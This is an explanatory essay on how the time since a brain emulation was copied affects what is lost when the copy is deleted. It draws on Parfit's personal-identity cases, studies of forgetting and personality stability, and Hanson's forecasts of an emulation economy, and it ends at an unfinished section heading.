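# Deleting a copied mind: how the time since it split from its original changes what is lost

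## Copies, splits and psychological connectedness

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. Since it is software, whoever holds the file could duplicate it and run both versions at once. The split is the moment when one mind becomes two. After the split, the two minds share a past but have separate experiences. Somebody may then delete one of them, called the copy here, while the other, called the original, continues.

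What a deletion destroys seems to depend on how long the copy has run since the split. After ten seconds, the copy has had almost no experiences that the original lacks, but after ten years it may have friends, debts and a trade that the original knows nothing about. People disagree about whether the later deletion is a different kind of act or differs only in degree, and about how bad the earliest deletions are.

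The case matters in practice because copying and deleting minds would be profitable. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described an employer who saves a worker's state at peak alertness, runs a fresh copy for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, though it would require deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds.

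Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the work on animals is at an early stage. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, a post announcing a survey of the field, defines a brain emulation as a computer model whose parts and inner workings are meant to correspond to those of a real brain, at a level of detail the builders choose. It says neuroscientists now collect enough data to attempt this for brains of under a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and zebrafish larvae. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have put a fruit fly's emulated brain into a virtual body. The company wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

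Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, explains that the fly brain model takes from the wiring map only the layout of the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. The rest comes from a second model's predictions or from single values applied to the whole brain. The map also doesn't record how contacts change with learning, which is a serious gap here because two copies that learned nothing would have little to make them diverge. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), discussing a later wave of fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first human brain on a computer is a few decades away.

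### Mara

Mara is an imaginary emulated worker. One Monday morning her employer copies her. Two minds now remember Mara's childhood, have her short temper and mean to ring her sister that evening. The original carries on with her usual work and the copy starts a separate job. The employer deletes the copy after either ten seconds, one day, one year or ten years.

These four figures are divergence times, meaning the time the copy has experienced since the split. Clock time could be very different, because an emulation might run faster than a biological brain. At a thousand times human speed, a year of the copy's life would take less than nine hours of the employer's time. To keep the comparison simple, both Maras run at the same speed.

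The example assumes that the copy is conscious, so the ten seconds or ten years can go well or badly for her. Much of the literature on emulation leaves this open. Shulman's economic argument works whether or not emulations have mental states, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in the survey mentioned above, set aside both consciousness and the preservation of personality. If the copy felt nothing, deleting her could still deprive her employer of a useful worker or her friends of a companion, but she would have no experiences to lose.

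No one merges the copy back into the original, either. If the original could take on the copy's memories, skills and plans from the year, much of that year would survive the deletion. The original must also survive. If she died at nine o'clock, deleting the copy ten seconds later would leave nothing of Mara, and the short interval would make no difference. Finally, deletion means that no saved state of the copy remains. An employer who keeps a snapshot from the copy's last moment has only stopped her and could start her again.

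None of this requires a view on which of the two is "really" Mara. In *Reasons and Persons*, the source of the terms used in most later discussion of copied people, Parfit (1984) distinguishes two senses of "the same". Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls and so not numerically identical. The two Maras are also qualitatively but not numerically identical at the instant of the split, and a moment later they are no longer qualitatively identical either.

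### Connectedness and continuity

John Locke proposed in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. Taken strictly, this means that people cannot forget anything they have done, but Parfit pointed out that he had forgotten putting on his shirt that morning. He revised the proposal to let chains of memory count where a direct memory is missing, and he added other links: between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between earlier and later stages of a lasting belief, desire or trait. This gave him two relations, one made of direct links and the other of chains of links.

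*Psychological connectedness* is the existence of particular direct psychological links. A person today may have thousands of these links to the same person yesterday, or only one.

*Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness is strong, roughly, when at least half as many direct links hold as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next.

On Monday evening, Mara's copy has thousands of direct psychological links to the Mara of nine o'clock. She remembers the morning, still intends to ring the sister, and loses her temper at the same things. Ten years later, few of those links remain. She has either made the call or forgotten about it, she has forgotten most of that morning, and her temper may be gone too. But on every day of those ten years she remembered much of the day before and carried on with plans she already had, so an unbroken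 chain still connects her to the Mara of nine o'clock.

Strong connectedness is not transitive, because it can hold between each day and the next without holding between the first day and the last. Suppose that each day preserves 99.9 per cent of the remaining direct links to nine o'clock. (The figure is invented, and real memories do not fade at a constant rate.) Almost nothing is lost from one day to the next, but after a year about 69 per cent of the links remain (0.999³⁶⁵), and after ten years less than 3 per cent (0.999³⁶⁵⁰). Parfit said that he was strongly connected to himself the day before but not to himself twenty years earlier, though he was the same person throughout.

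Continuity need not fade in this way. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit explains that it can be defined so that it has no degrees. It then holds only if every link in the chain is strong enough, so severe brain damage could break it but ordinary ageing would not.

So far the original is in the same position as the copy, and so is anyone who grows older. A split adds a second line of life, and no memory or intention passes from one line to the other. On Tuesday the original has no memory of the copy's Monday afternoon, and if the copy resolved that afternoon to apologise to a colleague, the original will not wake up with that resolution. The two are connected only because both are later stages of the Mara who existed before the split at nine o'clock, and neither is a later stage of the other. Shulman calls the emulations that continue from an earlier one its "descendants", and those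 that come from the same ancestor "copy-siblings".

*Fission, sameness, and survival* disputes this picture. It argues that *relation R*, the usual name for connectedness and continuity taken together, holds across the branches as well as along them. If so, either Parfit's notion of personal identity is circular, or relation R fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of persons "branching" has no content. The objection has some force if any trait or memory with a common source counts as a link, because the two Maras share many of those. Even then, the links cover only what the two had in common at nine o'clock. The copy's Monday afternoon has no counterpart in the original on any reading, and it is the part of her life that the original's survival preserves least.

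Philosophers also disagree about how many people to count when a mind splits. David Lewis held that there are two people from the start, who share all their early stages and later diverge. On that count, deletion ten seconds after the split ends a person who has had the whole of Mara's childhood. If the split instead produces two new people, the same deletion ends someone who is ten seconds old. The events are the same on both descriptions, which is a reason not to rely much on either. Parfit objected that Lewis's view counts one ordinary-looking person as two solely because of what happens to her later. He concluded that relation R is what matters in survival, and that personal identity, which is all or nothing, is the wrong thing to care about.

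### The Branch-Line Case

Parfit's best-known story starts with a machine for travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys a man's body while recording the state of every cell, and a second machine, on Mars, builds an exact Replica out of new matter. The Replica remembers the man's life up to when he pressed the button, and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think the man has travelled quickly to Mars, and others think he has died. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that he dies. Shulman points out that the question covered only a descendant who replaces the traveller, and not copy-siblings, who live at the same time.

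In the second half of the story, some years and many trips later, the man presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant tells him that the New Scanner records people without destroying them, and that he can soon speak to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a man in a white coat takes him aside and tells him that the scanner has been damaging hearts. The Replica will be healthy, but the man on Earth must expect cardiac failure within a few days.

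He talks to his Replica, who tries to console him. The Replica loves the man's wife and will look after the children with her. He has all the man's drafts and intentions for the unfinished book, so he can finish it as well as the man could have. The man admits that this is some comfort, though less than he expected when he used to say similar things to a dying friend. The two are clearly different people, since the Replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself. The man is on what Parfit calls the Branch Line, which ends after a few days, while the Main Line continues for another forty years.

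Parfit, in *A Response*, a short reply written after the book, gives two answers to how bad the man's position is. If the connections of memory, character and intention are what it is rational to care about, his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", because he has those connections with his Replica. But most people would think it nearly as bad as ordinary death, because soon nobody alive will be him. *The Branch-Line Case* (2023), notes for an undergraduate philosophy course, likewise reports that when the scanner does not destroy the traveller, most of us say that he has stayed on Earth and that the person on Mars is a copy.

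Parfit thought the common answer rested on the false belief that a person's survival involves a deep further fact beyond the physical and psychological connections. If there is no such fact, the dying man is not missing it, since nobody has ever had it. Parfit accepted that ordinary survival is then also no better than being destroyed and replicated. But he admitted that in the man's place he would find his own claims hard to believe.

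The reply distinguishes two sorts of concern that explain part of the disagreement. People want to go on living partly for the sake of other things, such as finishing a book or protecting a child, and the Replica can do these for them. People also fear death and pain directly, as things that will happen to them, and the Replica's good health helps much less with that fear. Readers who give most weight to the first concern will find Parfit's verdict easier to accept than those who give most weight to the second.

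Mara's copy is in the same position as the man on Earth in Parfit's story. Her line ends, while the original, like the Replica, lives on. In Parfit's story, though, the older body dies and the new one lives, whereas the employer deletes the newcomer. That reversal matters to someone who thinks a person is the same only while the same brain lasts. It matters much less if psychological connections are what count, since both lines start from the same moment with the same memories. A larger difference is that the man dies because of a fault in a machine, while Mara's employer chooses the deletion. Even if the copy has reason to feel comforted about her prospect, that would not settle whether the employer may delete her.

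The story also limits the overlap to a few days. In that time the man has received bad news, had a conversation and formed some thoughts about both. The Replica shares nearly everything else in him and can continue the book from the page where the man left it. If the man's heart had lasted another ten years, the Replica would still continue the man who pressed the button, but he would know nothing of a second book the man had begun since then, or of the people the man had come to love. He could no longer promise to take up the man's life where it was about to stop, because he would not have lived the last ten years of it. How much of the consolation is left after a day or a year depends on how fast the two lives diverge.

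## How fast two copies grow apart

After the split, the copy grows apart from its original in two ways, at very different speeds. It immediately starts to collect experiences, memories, skills, friendships and commitments that the original lacks, and this *unshared life* keeps growing. Its character, values and abilities start out exactly like the original's and drift away from them over years. After a full year, a copy could still have the original's temper and most of her opinions. So the question of how different the two Maras are after a year has two answers, which are easy to confuse.

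Unshared life starts to grow only if the two minds receive different inputs or a random element affects them differently. Without either, two runs of an emulation would stay identical for as long as they ran. Mara's copy starts a separate job, so the two stop matching almost at once.

Nobody has copied a person, so the evidence has to come from people who live one life each. Studies that follow one person over time are a better guide than studies of identical twins, because each Mara is a continuation of the woman who existed at nine o'clock. Twins separate before either of them has a mind, and how far they grow apart with age depends on how different lives affect people with the same genes. The two Maras also start with the same memories, skills, habits and plans, so they begin much closer together than any twins do.

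### How much of the unshared life lasts

The copy gains new experience at a steady rate but forgets most of it. In 1880, Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how fast people forget, using himself as the only subject. He learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn them again. His measure, *savings*, is the share of the original effort that isn't needed the second time. Someone who needed 25 repetitions the first time and 20 the second has saved 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent.

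Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment. Dros, aged 22, spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning lists of Dutch-sounding syllables. His savings were 47 per cent after twenty minutes, 32 per cent after a day and 17 per cent after six days, compared with 58, 34 and 25 per cent for Ebbinghaus. After 31 days Dros saved only 4 per cent, while Ebbinghaus saved 21 per cent and the two subjects of an earlier German replication saved 26 and 20. Dros had learned all the one-month lists near the start, when he was learning faster, and correcting for that raises his figure to about 14 per cent. All four people forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

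Savings can remain even when a person can no longer recite anything, so the measure picks up faint traces. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that it does not depend on how strongly the person first learned the material. But nonsense syllables have no meaning and no connection to anyone's life. The curve is therefore a poor guide to how fast the copy forgets her first conversation with a new colleague on Monday, though it is a fair guide to how fast she forgets that day's door codes and exact wordings.

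Memories of life events last longer. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) tested himself on 2,691 notes from 24 years of his own diary. He had written the notes without planning to use them and had never reread them. He remembered a little under two thirds of the events. He dated only 2 per cent of them correctly, and on average he was wrong by about a year and a half. People tend to write down what seems worth noting, so he must remember a smaller share of everything that happened to him. The best predictor of whether he remembered an event was how often he had gone over it since.

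In the experiment described in *Rich autobiographical memory recall benefits from both novelty and similarity*, volunteers recorded daily events and took a memory test about two weeks after the last entry. They saw the titles they had given to 1,673 events, rated how vividly they remembered each, and described 565 in full. They had richer memories of events that were new to them and of events that resembled other days. Both effects would apply to a copy in a new job, with novelty helping her remember the first week and repetition helping her remember the later routine. If the original works in a similar office, though, their memories may differ in date and detail but have much the same content.

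The two Maras also forget parts of the life they shared, though not necessarily the same parts. Suppose that after some years each has kept a random 70 per cent of the memories they had at nine o'clock. Then both still have 49 per cent of them (0.7 × 0.7), only one has another 42 per cent, and neither has the remaining 9 per cent. Real forgetting is less random. Storms remembered striking and emotional events better, and both Maras found the same childhood events striking, so they will tend to keep the same ones. But if the copy often tells her new colleagues about a school trip that the original never mentions, the copy may become the only one who remembers it. Most of their shared memories are already years old at the split and past the steep part of the forgetting curve, so their childhood should fade slowly in both of them, and the weekend before the split quickly.

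### How far a person's character moves

Psychologists usually measure the stability of character by giving a group of people the same questionnaire twice, years apart, and correlating the scores. This correlation, called *rank-order stability*, is 1 if everyone has kept their place relative to the others and 0 if the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies and adjusted the results to a common gap of 6.7 years. Stability over that gap was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. Bleidorn and her co-authors (2022) updated this work in *Personality Stability and Change*, with newer data on 178,503 people. They confirmed the rise in early life but found little further rise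 after 25. The older estimates had grouped people into age bands, some of which rested on a handful of studies. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, noted that some research does not show the previously reported pattern of stability rising until midlife and then falling.

Cognitive abilities change at a similar pace. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, pooled 205 studies of 87,408 people and found a correlation of 0.76 between 20-year-olds' scores and their scores five years later. This figure covers general abilities, not acquired skills. The copy could learn to weld while the original learns bookkeeping, and the two could still score alike on a reasoning test, so a learned trade counts as unshared life.

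Fewer studies of this kind have looked at values, but willingness to take risks is a reasonable stand-in for part of them. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, analysed 358 measures of risk-taking, covering 579,114 people. Correlations between repeated tests fell substantially as the time between them grew, but some stability remained over the long term, much as it does for personality. Different measures agreed poorly with one another, so it is doubtful that they all capture a single preference.

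### Removing measurement error

These correlations make people look more changeable than they are. Someone who fills in a questionnaire twice in one week will answer some items differently because her mood has changed, she is distracted or she reads a question differently. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of one personality questionnaire, argues that retests about two weeks apart mostly measure this kind of noise, because real change is unlikely in so short a time. It cites earlier work in which the typical correlation for single questions was already down to about 0.70 after one day.

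Measurement noise is worst in tests based on behaviour, such as choosing between lotteries. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of the variation in people's scores on such tasks is noise. If an employer copied a thousand workers and tested all the pairs immediately, the scores of copies and originals would correlate at only about 0.25, even though each pair would still be practically identical.

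Three rounds of testing are enough to estimate the noise, because real change accumulates with time while noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, however long the gap. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports tests of medical students in their first, third and sixth years. Averaged over five traits, the scores correlated at 0.68 between the first and third years, 0.69 between the third and sixth, and 0.56 between the first and sixth. Multiplying the correlations for the two shorter gaps gives 0.47, which is lower than 0.56 because the product includes the noise twice and the correlation for the full gap includes it once. Dividing 0.47 by 0.56 gives the noise factor, about 0.83. Dividing 0.56 by that factor gives the students' real stability from first to sixth year, about 0.68.

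This calculation assumes that the questionnaire is equally noisy each time and that change in one period is unrelated to change in the next. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, points out that three rounds are too few to test such assumptions. The correction is still a useful check. Applying the same factor to Roberts and DelVecchio's 6.7-year figure for age 30 raises it from 0.64 to 0.77, or about 0.96 a year. *Personality over Time* (2021), on the same blog, uses a much older set of retests by the psychologist Crook and also arrives at 0.96 a year, or about 0.65 over ten years if the rate is constant.

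The rate cannot stay constant for a lifetime. At 0.96 a year, the correlation would fall to 0.13 after fifty years. *Sixteen going on sixty-six* (2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in adolescence and fifty years later, and found a correlation of 0.31 after correction for error. Traits change faster in adolescence than at 30, so the real gap between prediction and result is even larger. Either drift slows with age or some part of character, perhaps the part that depends on genes, hardly changes. *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* discusses one model in which 80 per cent of the differences between older people are permanent, but that model also predicts that traits will be as stable over twenty years as over ten, and large American surveys do not support this.

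### From one life to two

All these studies compare a person with her earlier self. The copy and the original have each changed since nine o'clock, so they should differ more from each other than either does from Mara as she was then.

Let X be a trait at the split, such as short temper, measured in standard deviations from the average person. Suppose that a year or a decade later each Mara's temper correlates r with X. Then

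copy = rX + e

original = rX + f

where e and f are the changes that X does not predict. If e and f are also unrelated to each other, the two later tempers have only rX in common, and the correlation between them is r × r, or r². If each branch correlates 0.95 with the starting point, the branches correlate about 0.90 with each other. If each correlates 0.70, they correlate only 0.49.

When traits drift at a constant rate, squaring the correlation between a person's earlier and later traits has the same effect as doubling the time between them. Ten years after a split, the copy and the original have each changed separately for ten years. They are therefore about as alike as a person is to herself twenty years earlier.

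Permanent parts of character make the copies more alike than r² suggests. Suppose that half of the differences in temper between people come from permanent causes, and that the other half's correlation with its starting point has fallen to 0.4. Each Mara then correlates 0.70 with the starting point overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Both copies share the permanent half, so only the changing half's correlation is squared, and they correlate 0.58 with each other (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4²), not the 0.49 that r² gives. Doubling the interval still gives the right answer here, so it is the safer of the two rules.

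Squaring published correlations without correcting them for measurement error also makes copies seem to grow apart much faster than they do. For the medical students, squaring the raw correlation of 0.56 gives 0.31, while squaring the corrected one gives 0.46.

Even a corrected correlation describes a group and does not predict what will happen to one Mara. It also misses any change that everyone goes through. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) followed average trait levels in eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that these averages change over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction, health and income do, and often more. If people generally become calmer with age, both Maras will too. Each will be less like the Mara of nine o'clock, but this change will not make them less like each other.

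The weakest assumption is that e and f are unrelated. Two Maras with the same friends, manager and news will tend to change in the same directions, which slows their divergence. Different surroundings remove this effect, and a copy who tries to be unlike her original could push the correlation below r². In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy of emulated workers, Hanson (2016) expects copying to become an important event in an emulation's sense of who she is, and newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Nobody can say whether the influences that keep copies similar would be stronger than those that make them differ, and the answer would depend heavily on where employers put their copies.

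### How connected people feel to their future selves

Some research has asked people to judge psychological connectedness as a whole, rather than separate parts of it such as traits and memories. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, Bartels and Rips (2010) asked 39 American undergraduates to compare themselves with the people they expected to be in 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. The students considered their personality, likes, beliefs, values, ambitions and ideals, and gave a rating from 0 ("completely different") to 100 ("exactly the same"). The ratings fell as the future self became more distant, and they fell in much the same way when 28 other students answered by adjusting the overlap between two circles.

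The students also said how much money they would need later to match a smaller sum sooner. They were more impatient over the intervals in which they expected to change more (the typical correlation between the drop in connectedness and patience was −0.65). The relationship was much weaker when different students were compared at a single delay. Students who expected to change a lot in twenty years were not reliably more impatient over that period than those who expected to change little, and an earlier study by Shane Frederick had found almost no relationship of this kind. Bartels and Rips acknowledged that many things, including people's sense of time, change quickly at first and more slowly later, and that any of these might produce the same correlation.

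They therefore ran three further experiments about invented characters who go through a life-changing event, such as a religious conversion, at different dates. Participants preferred the characters to receive benefits before the change and bear costs after it. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) altered people's sense of continuity with their future selves, and those who felt less continuity were more willing to take a smaller reward sooner. Together, these experiments make it likely that how connected people feel to their future selves affects how much they care about their futures.

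Judging by the invented characters, two copies may grow apart in jumps. A copy of Mara who converts to a new religion, marries or loses a close friend in her second month could differ more from the original than another copy would after two quiet years. If so, the time since the split is only a rough substitute for what has happened to her.

The ratings are weak evidence of how fast two copies would grow apart. They are students' guesses about their futures, they cover no span shorter than a year, and they compare a person with her later self rather than with a second person who shares her past. The students may also underestimate how much character changes. When Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various things change between the ages of 15 and 90, the respondents rated personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list, but the surveys contradicted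 them.

### Experienced time and clock time

So far, time has meant the time a copy experiences. Speeding up an emulation means running the whole model of the brain faster, so the copy's learning, forgetting and changes of character should speed up along with its experience. A copy running at a thousand times human speed lives through a thousand days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. Hanson calls such an emulation a "kilo-em" and expects this to be the typical speed. At a thousandth of human speed, a copy would experience only 86 seconds in the same day.

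If both Maras run fast, each has drifted for 2.7 years by the next morning, for a total of 5.5 years of drift between them. At 0.96 a year, their traits would correlate at about 0.80. If only the copy runs fast and the original lives at human speed, nearly all the drift is in the copy, and the correlation is about 0.89. The distance between two copies depends on the total time both have lived since the split, so doubling the copy's time is right only when they run at the same speed. In either case, the copy has lived 2.7 years that the original did not share.

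Speed also affects who is in that life. If the fast copy rang her sister, who still lives at human speed, a ten-minute call would last almost a week for her. She would find it very hard to keep up old friendships, and most of her new friends would be other fast emulations. After one day of ordinary time, she could therefore have a new circle of friends whom the original has never met.

In the economy Hanson describes, he expects most of the work to go to *spurs*, copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks would take about an hour of experienced time, which is 3.6 seconds of clock time for a kilo-em. An employer could run and delete a thousand of these copies one after another in an hour, and none would become noticeably different in character from the original.

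### Mara's four deletion times

The table applies the rate of 0.96 a year to a single trait, with both Maras running at the same speed and drifting independently. The last column gives the typical difference between the two Maras as a share of the typical difference between two random people. If the Maras' scores correlate at c, that share is √(1 − c).

| Time since the split | On the clock, at 1,000 times human speed | Correlation between copy and original | Difference, compared with two random people |
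|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 0.01 seconds | above 0.9999999 | less than 0.02% |
| One day | 86 seconds | 0.9998 | 1.5% |
| One year | 8.8 hours | 0.92 | 28% |
| Ten years | 3.7 days | about 0.4 | about 75% |

The first two rows scale down a yearly rate to intervals shorter than any study of character has covered, so they show only that the expected drift is far too small to detect.

In the first ten seconds after the split, the copy can look round the room and perhaps finish a thought, and those are her only experiences that the original doesn't share. The shortest interval in the forgetting experiments was about twenty minutes, so they cannot show how much of those ten seconds she would have remembered. That depends on how brains turn experience into stable memory.

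After one day, the copy has memories of about sixteen waking hours that the original lacks. She would have forgotten much of the detail within a week, but not necessarily the important parts. If she promised to help a colleague on Thursday or heard something that changed her mind about her job, she has a commitment or a belief that the original does not share. Her character is still effectively the same as the original's.

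After one year, somebody who knew the original well would still recognise the copy's temper and sense of humour but would know almost nothing about her current life. She has done a year of work, learned new skills and met people who know her and not the original. The difference in character is also larger than the correlation of 0.92 suggests. If character drifts randomly at a steady rate, the typical difference at first grows roughly with the square root of time, so more than a third of the difference after ten years is already present after one.

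After ten years the two are still more alike than strangers, but on many traits only slightly. The estimate is least certain at ten years. Using Roberts and DelVecchio's figures for different ages, corrected as before, the correlation would be about 0.3 for copies of a college student and about 0.7 for copies of someone over 50, although the 2022 update casts doubt on most of the difference after age 25. Whatever the correlation, the copy has lived ten years that the original hasn't. Even if she has forgotten most of the individual days, she still has the trade, friendships and obligations that came out of them.

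## Deletion compared with forgetting, from one evening to ten years

On one view, deleting the copy destroys only what she has lived through since the split. People who take this view often compare deletion with forgetting, because someone who forgets an evening also loses only that evening. They may be wrong, since the copy perhaps also loses a future of her own. The comparison can fail for other reasons too.

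### The sleeping pill and the party

Parfit had experienced this kind of loss after taking sleeping pills. They let him stay awake for an hour, but the next morning he remembered nothing from the second half of it. He called this retrograde amnesia, though doctors usually use that term for the loss of memories formed before the drug or injury. During that half hour he could remember his past as usual, but his new thoughts would be lost, so he described himself as being on a "psychological branch-line" that would end when he fell asleep.

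Suppose he had been worrying about a practical problem and solved it in that half hour. Normally he would only have to decide what to do. Here he would also have to write himself a letter, as if to another person, and leave it where he was bound to see it. He didn't remember ever doing this, but he once found such a letter under his razor.

In *Personal identity and division*, his notes for a philosophy course, Speaks (2018) points out that nobody finds the idea of taking such a pill terrifying. Remembering the half hour might be better, but only a little. He says much the same about the Branch-Line Case, where it would be only a little better if the Replica also had the thoughts of the man left on Earth. If Parfit enjoyed the half hour, forgetting it doesn't change the fact that he enjoyed it. The same is true of anything the copy enjoyed before her deletion.

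In a 1994 essay in the magazine Extropy, Hanson compared deleting a copy to forgetting a drunken evening. He imagined an emulation deciding whether to make a copy for a risky venture. The venture might pay very well, but the copy would probably fail, run out of money and lose the hardware she ran on. Many people would refuse because they dislike the idea of such a "death". Others might think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since "they" would lose only their experiences since the copying. Hanson put "they" in quotation marks, and the comparison depends on whether the word can cover both the deleted copy and the surviving original, as it covers both the person who drinks at a party and the person who wakes up the next day.

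In his 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson describes someone who takes a drug at the start of a party so that she will never remember it. Near the end, she could think that she is about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember any of this, or that she will go on tomorrow without remembering what she did. Similarly, a copy made for a short task can think of herself as a new creature with a short life or as part of a larger creature that won't remember this part. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along". In his book, he also expects them to see the end of such a copy as choosing not to remember a part of themselves.

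Hanson's prediction rests on selection. Emulations who hate ending copies would make fewer of them and lose work to those who don't mind, so after many rounds of copying, most emulations would be descended from ones who didn't mind. But the same pressure would favour emulations who believed that the copy dies and were willing to die for the others. So even if Hanson is right about how emulations would feel, their calm would not be evidence that little is lost when a copy is deleted.

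### What a blackout leaves behind

Someone who blacks out usually keeps more of the evening than she can recall. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, notes that a drunkard who passes out every night still has confused and embarrassing images of what he did. He also becomes drunk gradually and partly under his own control, and his drunkenness affects his daytime life in many ways. He might wake with a bruise, or dislike someone without remembering their quarrel. Ebbinghaus's relearning test might detect further traces.

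The original has no traces of the copy's day. If the copy spends Monday evening learning a song, the original will need as many attempts to learn it on Tuesday as if the copy had never learned it. A drug that matched deletion exactly would have to return a partygoer's whole brain to its state at the start of the party. No one has taken such a drug, so people's relaxed attitude to forgetting a party is evidence only about a milder loss. For a single evening the difference may be slight, because most evenings leave few traces.

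Sider also describes a case in which the forgetting is complete and happens every day. His Walter Mitty, adapted from a James Thurber story, leads a dull suburban life and daydreams about fighting crime. Every night he gets up and actually does it. At night he remembers his days and his earlier nights, but by day he remembers none of the nights and doesn't know they happen.

Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty and can properly regret what he did during the day. But Sider denies that Daytime Mitty will be Nighttime Mitty. Daytime Mitty most wants to fight crime, yet if he found out that Nighttime Mitty does so, he would think that some lucky person was using his body to live his dream, not that his own life had improved. Even if he learned that Nighttime Mitty faced torture, he would stop being afraid after enough mornings of waking up with no memory of pain.

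Mara would be in a similar position if her employer copied her every morning and deleted the copy every evening. Each copy would remember being Mara, as Nighttime Mitty remembers his days, but Mara would never remember being a copy. Hanson expects each copy to see herself as part of a larger creature. If Sider is right, Mara would gradually come to see the copies as other people.

Repetition is important to Sider's argument. After many nights that he can't remember, Daytime Mitty finds it pointless to look forward to the next one or plan for it. Sider admits he isn't sure why this knowledge should block anticipation. He also doubts that the case will persuade anyone who thinks a person is a living body, because on that view Mitty does fight crime without knowing it. But that view gives little comfort to the copy, who may run on different hardware from the original.

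### Whether it matters that the original runs at the same time

The drinker has only one stream of experience. The copy and the original live through different Mondays at the same time, and when the copy's stream stops, the original's doesn't continue it. Speaks doubts that this overlap matters much. He compares it with another of Parfit's cases, in which a student in a physics exam divides his mind for ten minutes, works on a different calculation in each half, and then reunites the halves to write up the better answer. This doesn't sound frightening, but the student keeps the results of both calculations, whereas no one merges Mara's copy back into the original. The case shows at most that having two streams at once is harmless when neither is lost.

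Pruss (2020) makes a stronger argument in *Partial amnesia and fission*, beginning with an ordinary blackout. Bob starts drinking at nine in the evening, makes a fool of himself at eleven and passes out at midnight. When he wakes at nine the next morning, he remembers nothing after ten the night before. He is obviously the same man who made a fool of himself. But this is hard to explain if identity depends on chains of memory, because no such chain leads from the morning back to eleven o'clock.

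The theory can be repaired by letting the links run in both directions. In the morning Bob remembers nine o'clock, and at eleven he also remembered nine o'clock, so the morning and eleven o'clock are linked through nine o'clock. But this makes an ordinary blackout look like a split. One line of memory runs from nine o'clock to midnight and stops, while the other follows it for a while and then skips to the morning. Some philosophers hold that a split kills the person who divides, and others that there were two people all along. Pruss thinks both answers are absurd in Bob's case.

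The claim that splitting is death is hard to accept even when the split is real. Speaks imagines a patient whom surgeons can save only by transplanting one or both halves of her brain into new bodies, with a 60 per cent chance of success for each half. If dividing would kill her, she survives only if exactly one transplant succeeds. Trying both would then give her a 48 per cent chance of surviving (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 60 per cent for trying one, so she should ask for only one. But surely she would want the surgeons to try both, which gives an 84 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

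Pruss argues that branches of a person deserve the same treatment whether or not they exist at the same time, so Bob's blackout can't be ruled out as a split just because his two branches never overlap. Suppose Bob drinks inside a time machine from midnight until two, then passes out and forgets those two hours, while the machine takes him back to midnight and puts him to bed. For two hours one Bob is drinking and another is asleep, yet it seems wrong to say that adding the machine has killed him or shown that he was always two people. A second version needs no travel into the past. If two branches run side by side, one of them could jump forward to a time after the other has ended, so that they no longer overlap. Pruss regards the need to treat both kinds of branches alike as a serious problem for memory theories of identity.

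With an emulation, the employer can produce the second version by pausing the original at nine on Monday, running the copy for a day, deleting the copy and then restarting the original. Only one Mara runs at a time. The copy has the same day and loses as much as she would if the original had been working in the next office. This supports Pruss's claim that simultaneity alone makes no difference.

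Even so, the important difference between deletion and a blackout is that nothing in the copy's day shaped the mind that carries on. Bob's brain went through the evening and may have kept some effects of it, and the time-travelling Bob also reached his bed by way of the two hours of drinking. The paused original never went through the copy's Monday in any order.

Temporary amnesia makes this difference clearer. Suppose Bob's memory of the late evening comes back at noon. A theory that counted only memories he can retrieve would struggle to explain why he was already the same man at nine in the morning. Its defenders could also count memories that his brain still holds but can't retrieve. That would help with Bob, but the original has no memory of the copy's day, retrievable or not, so on this version of the theory deletion isn't amnesia.

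### Shriya's backups

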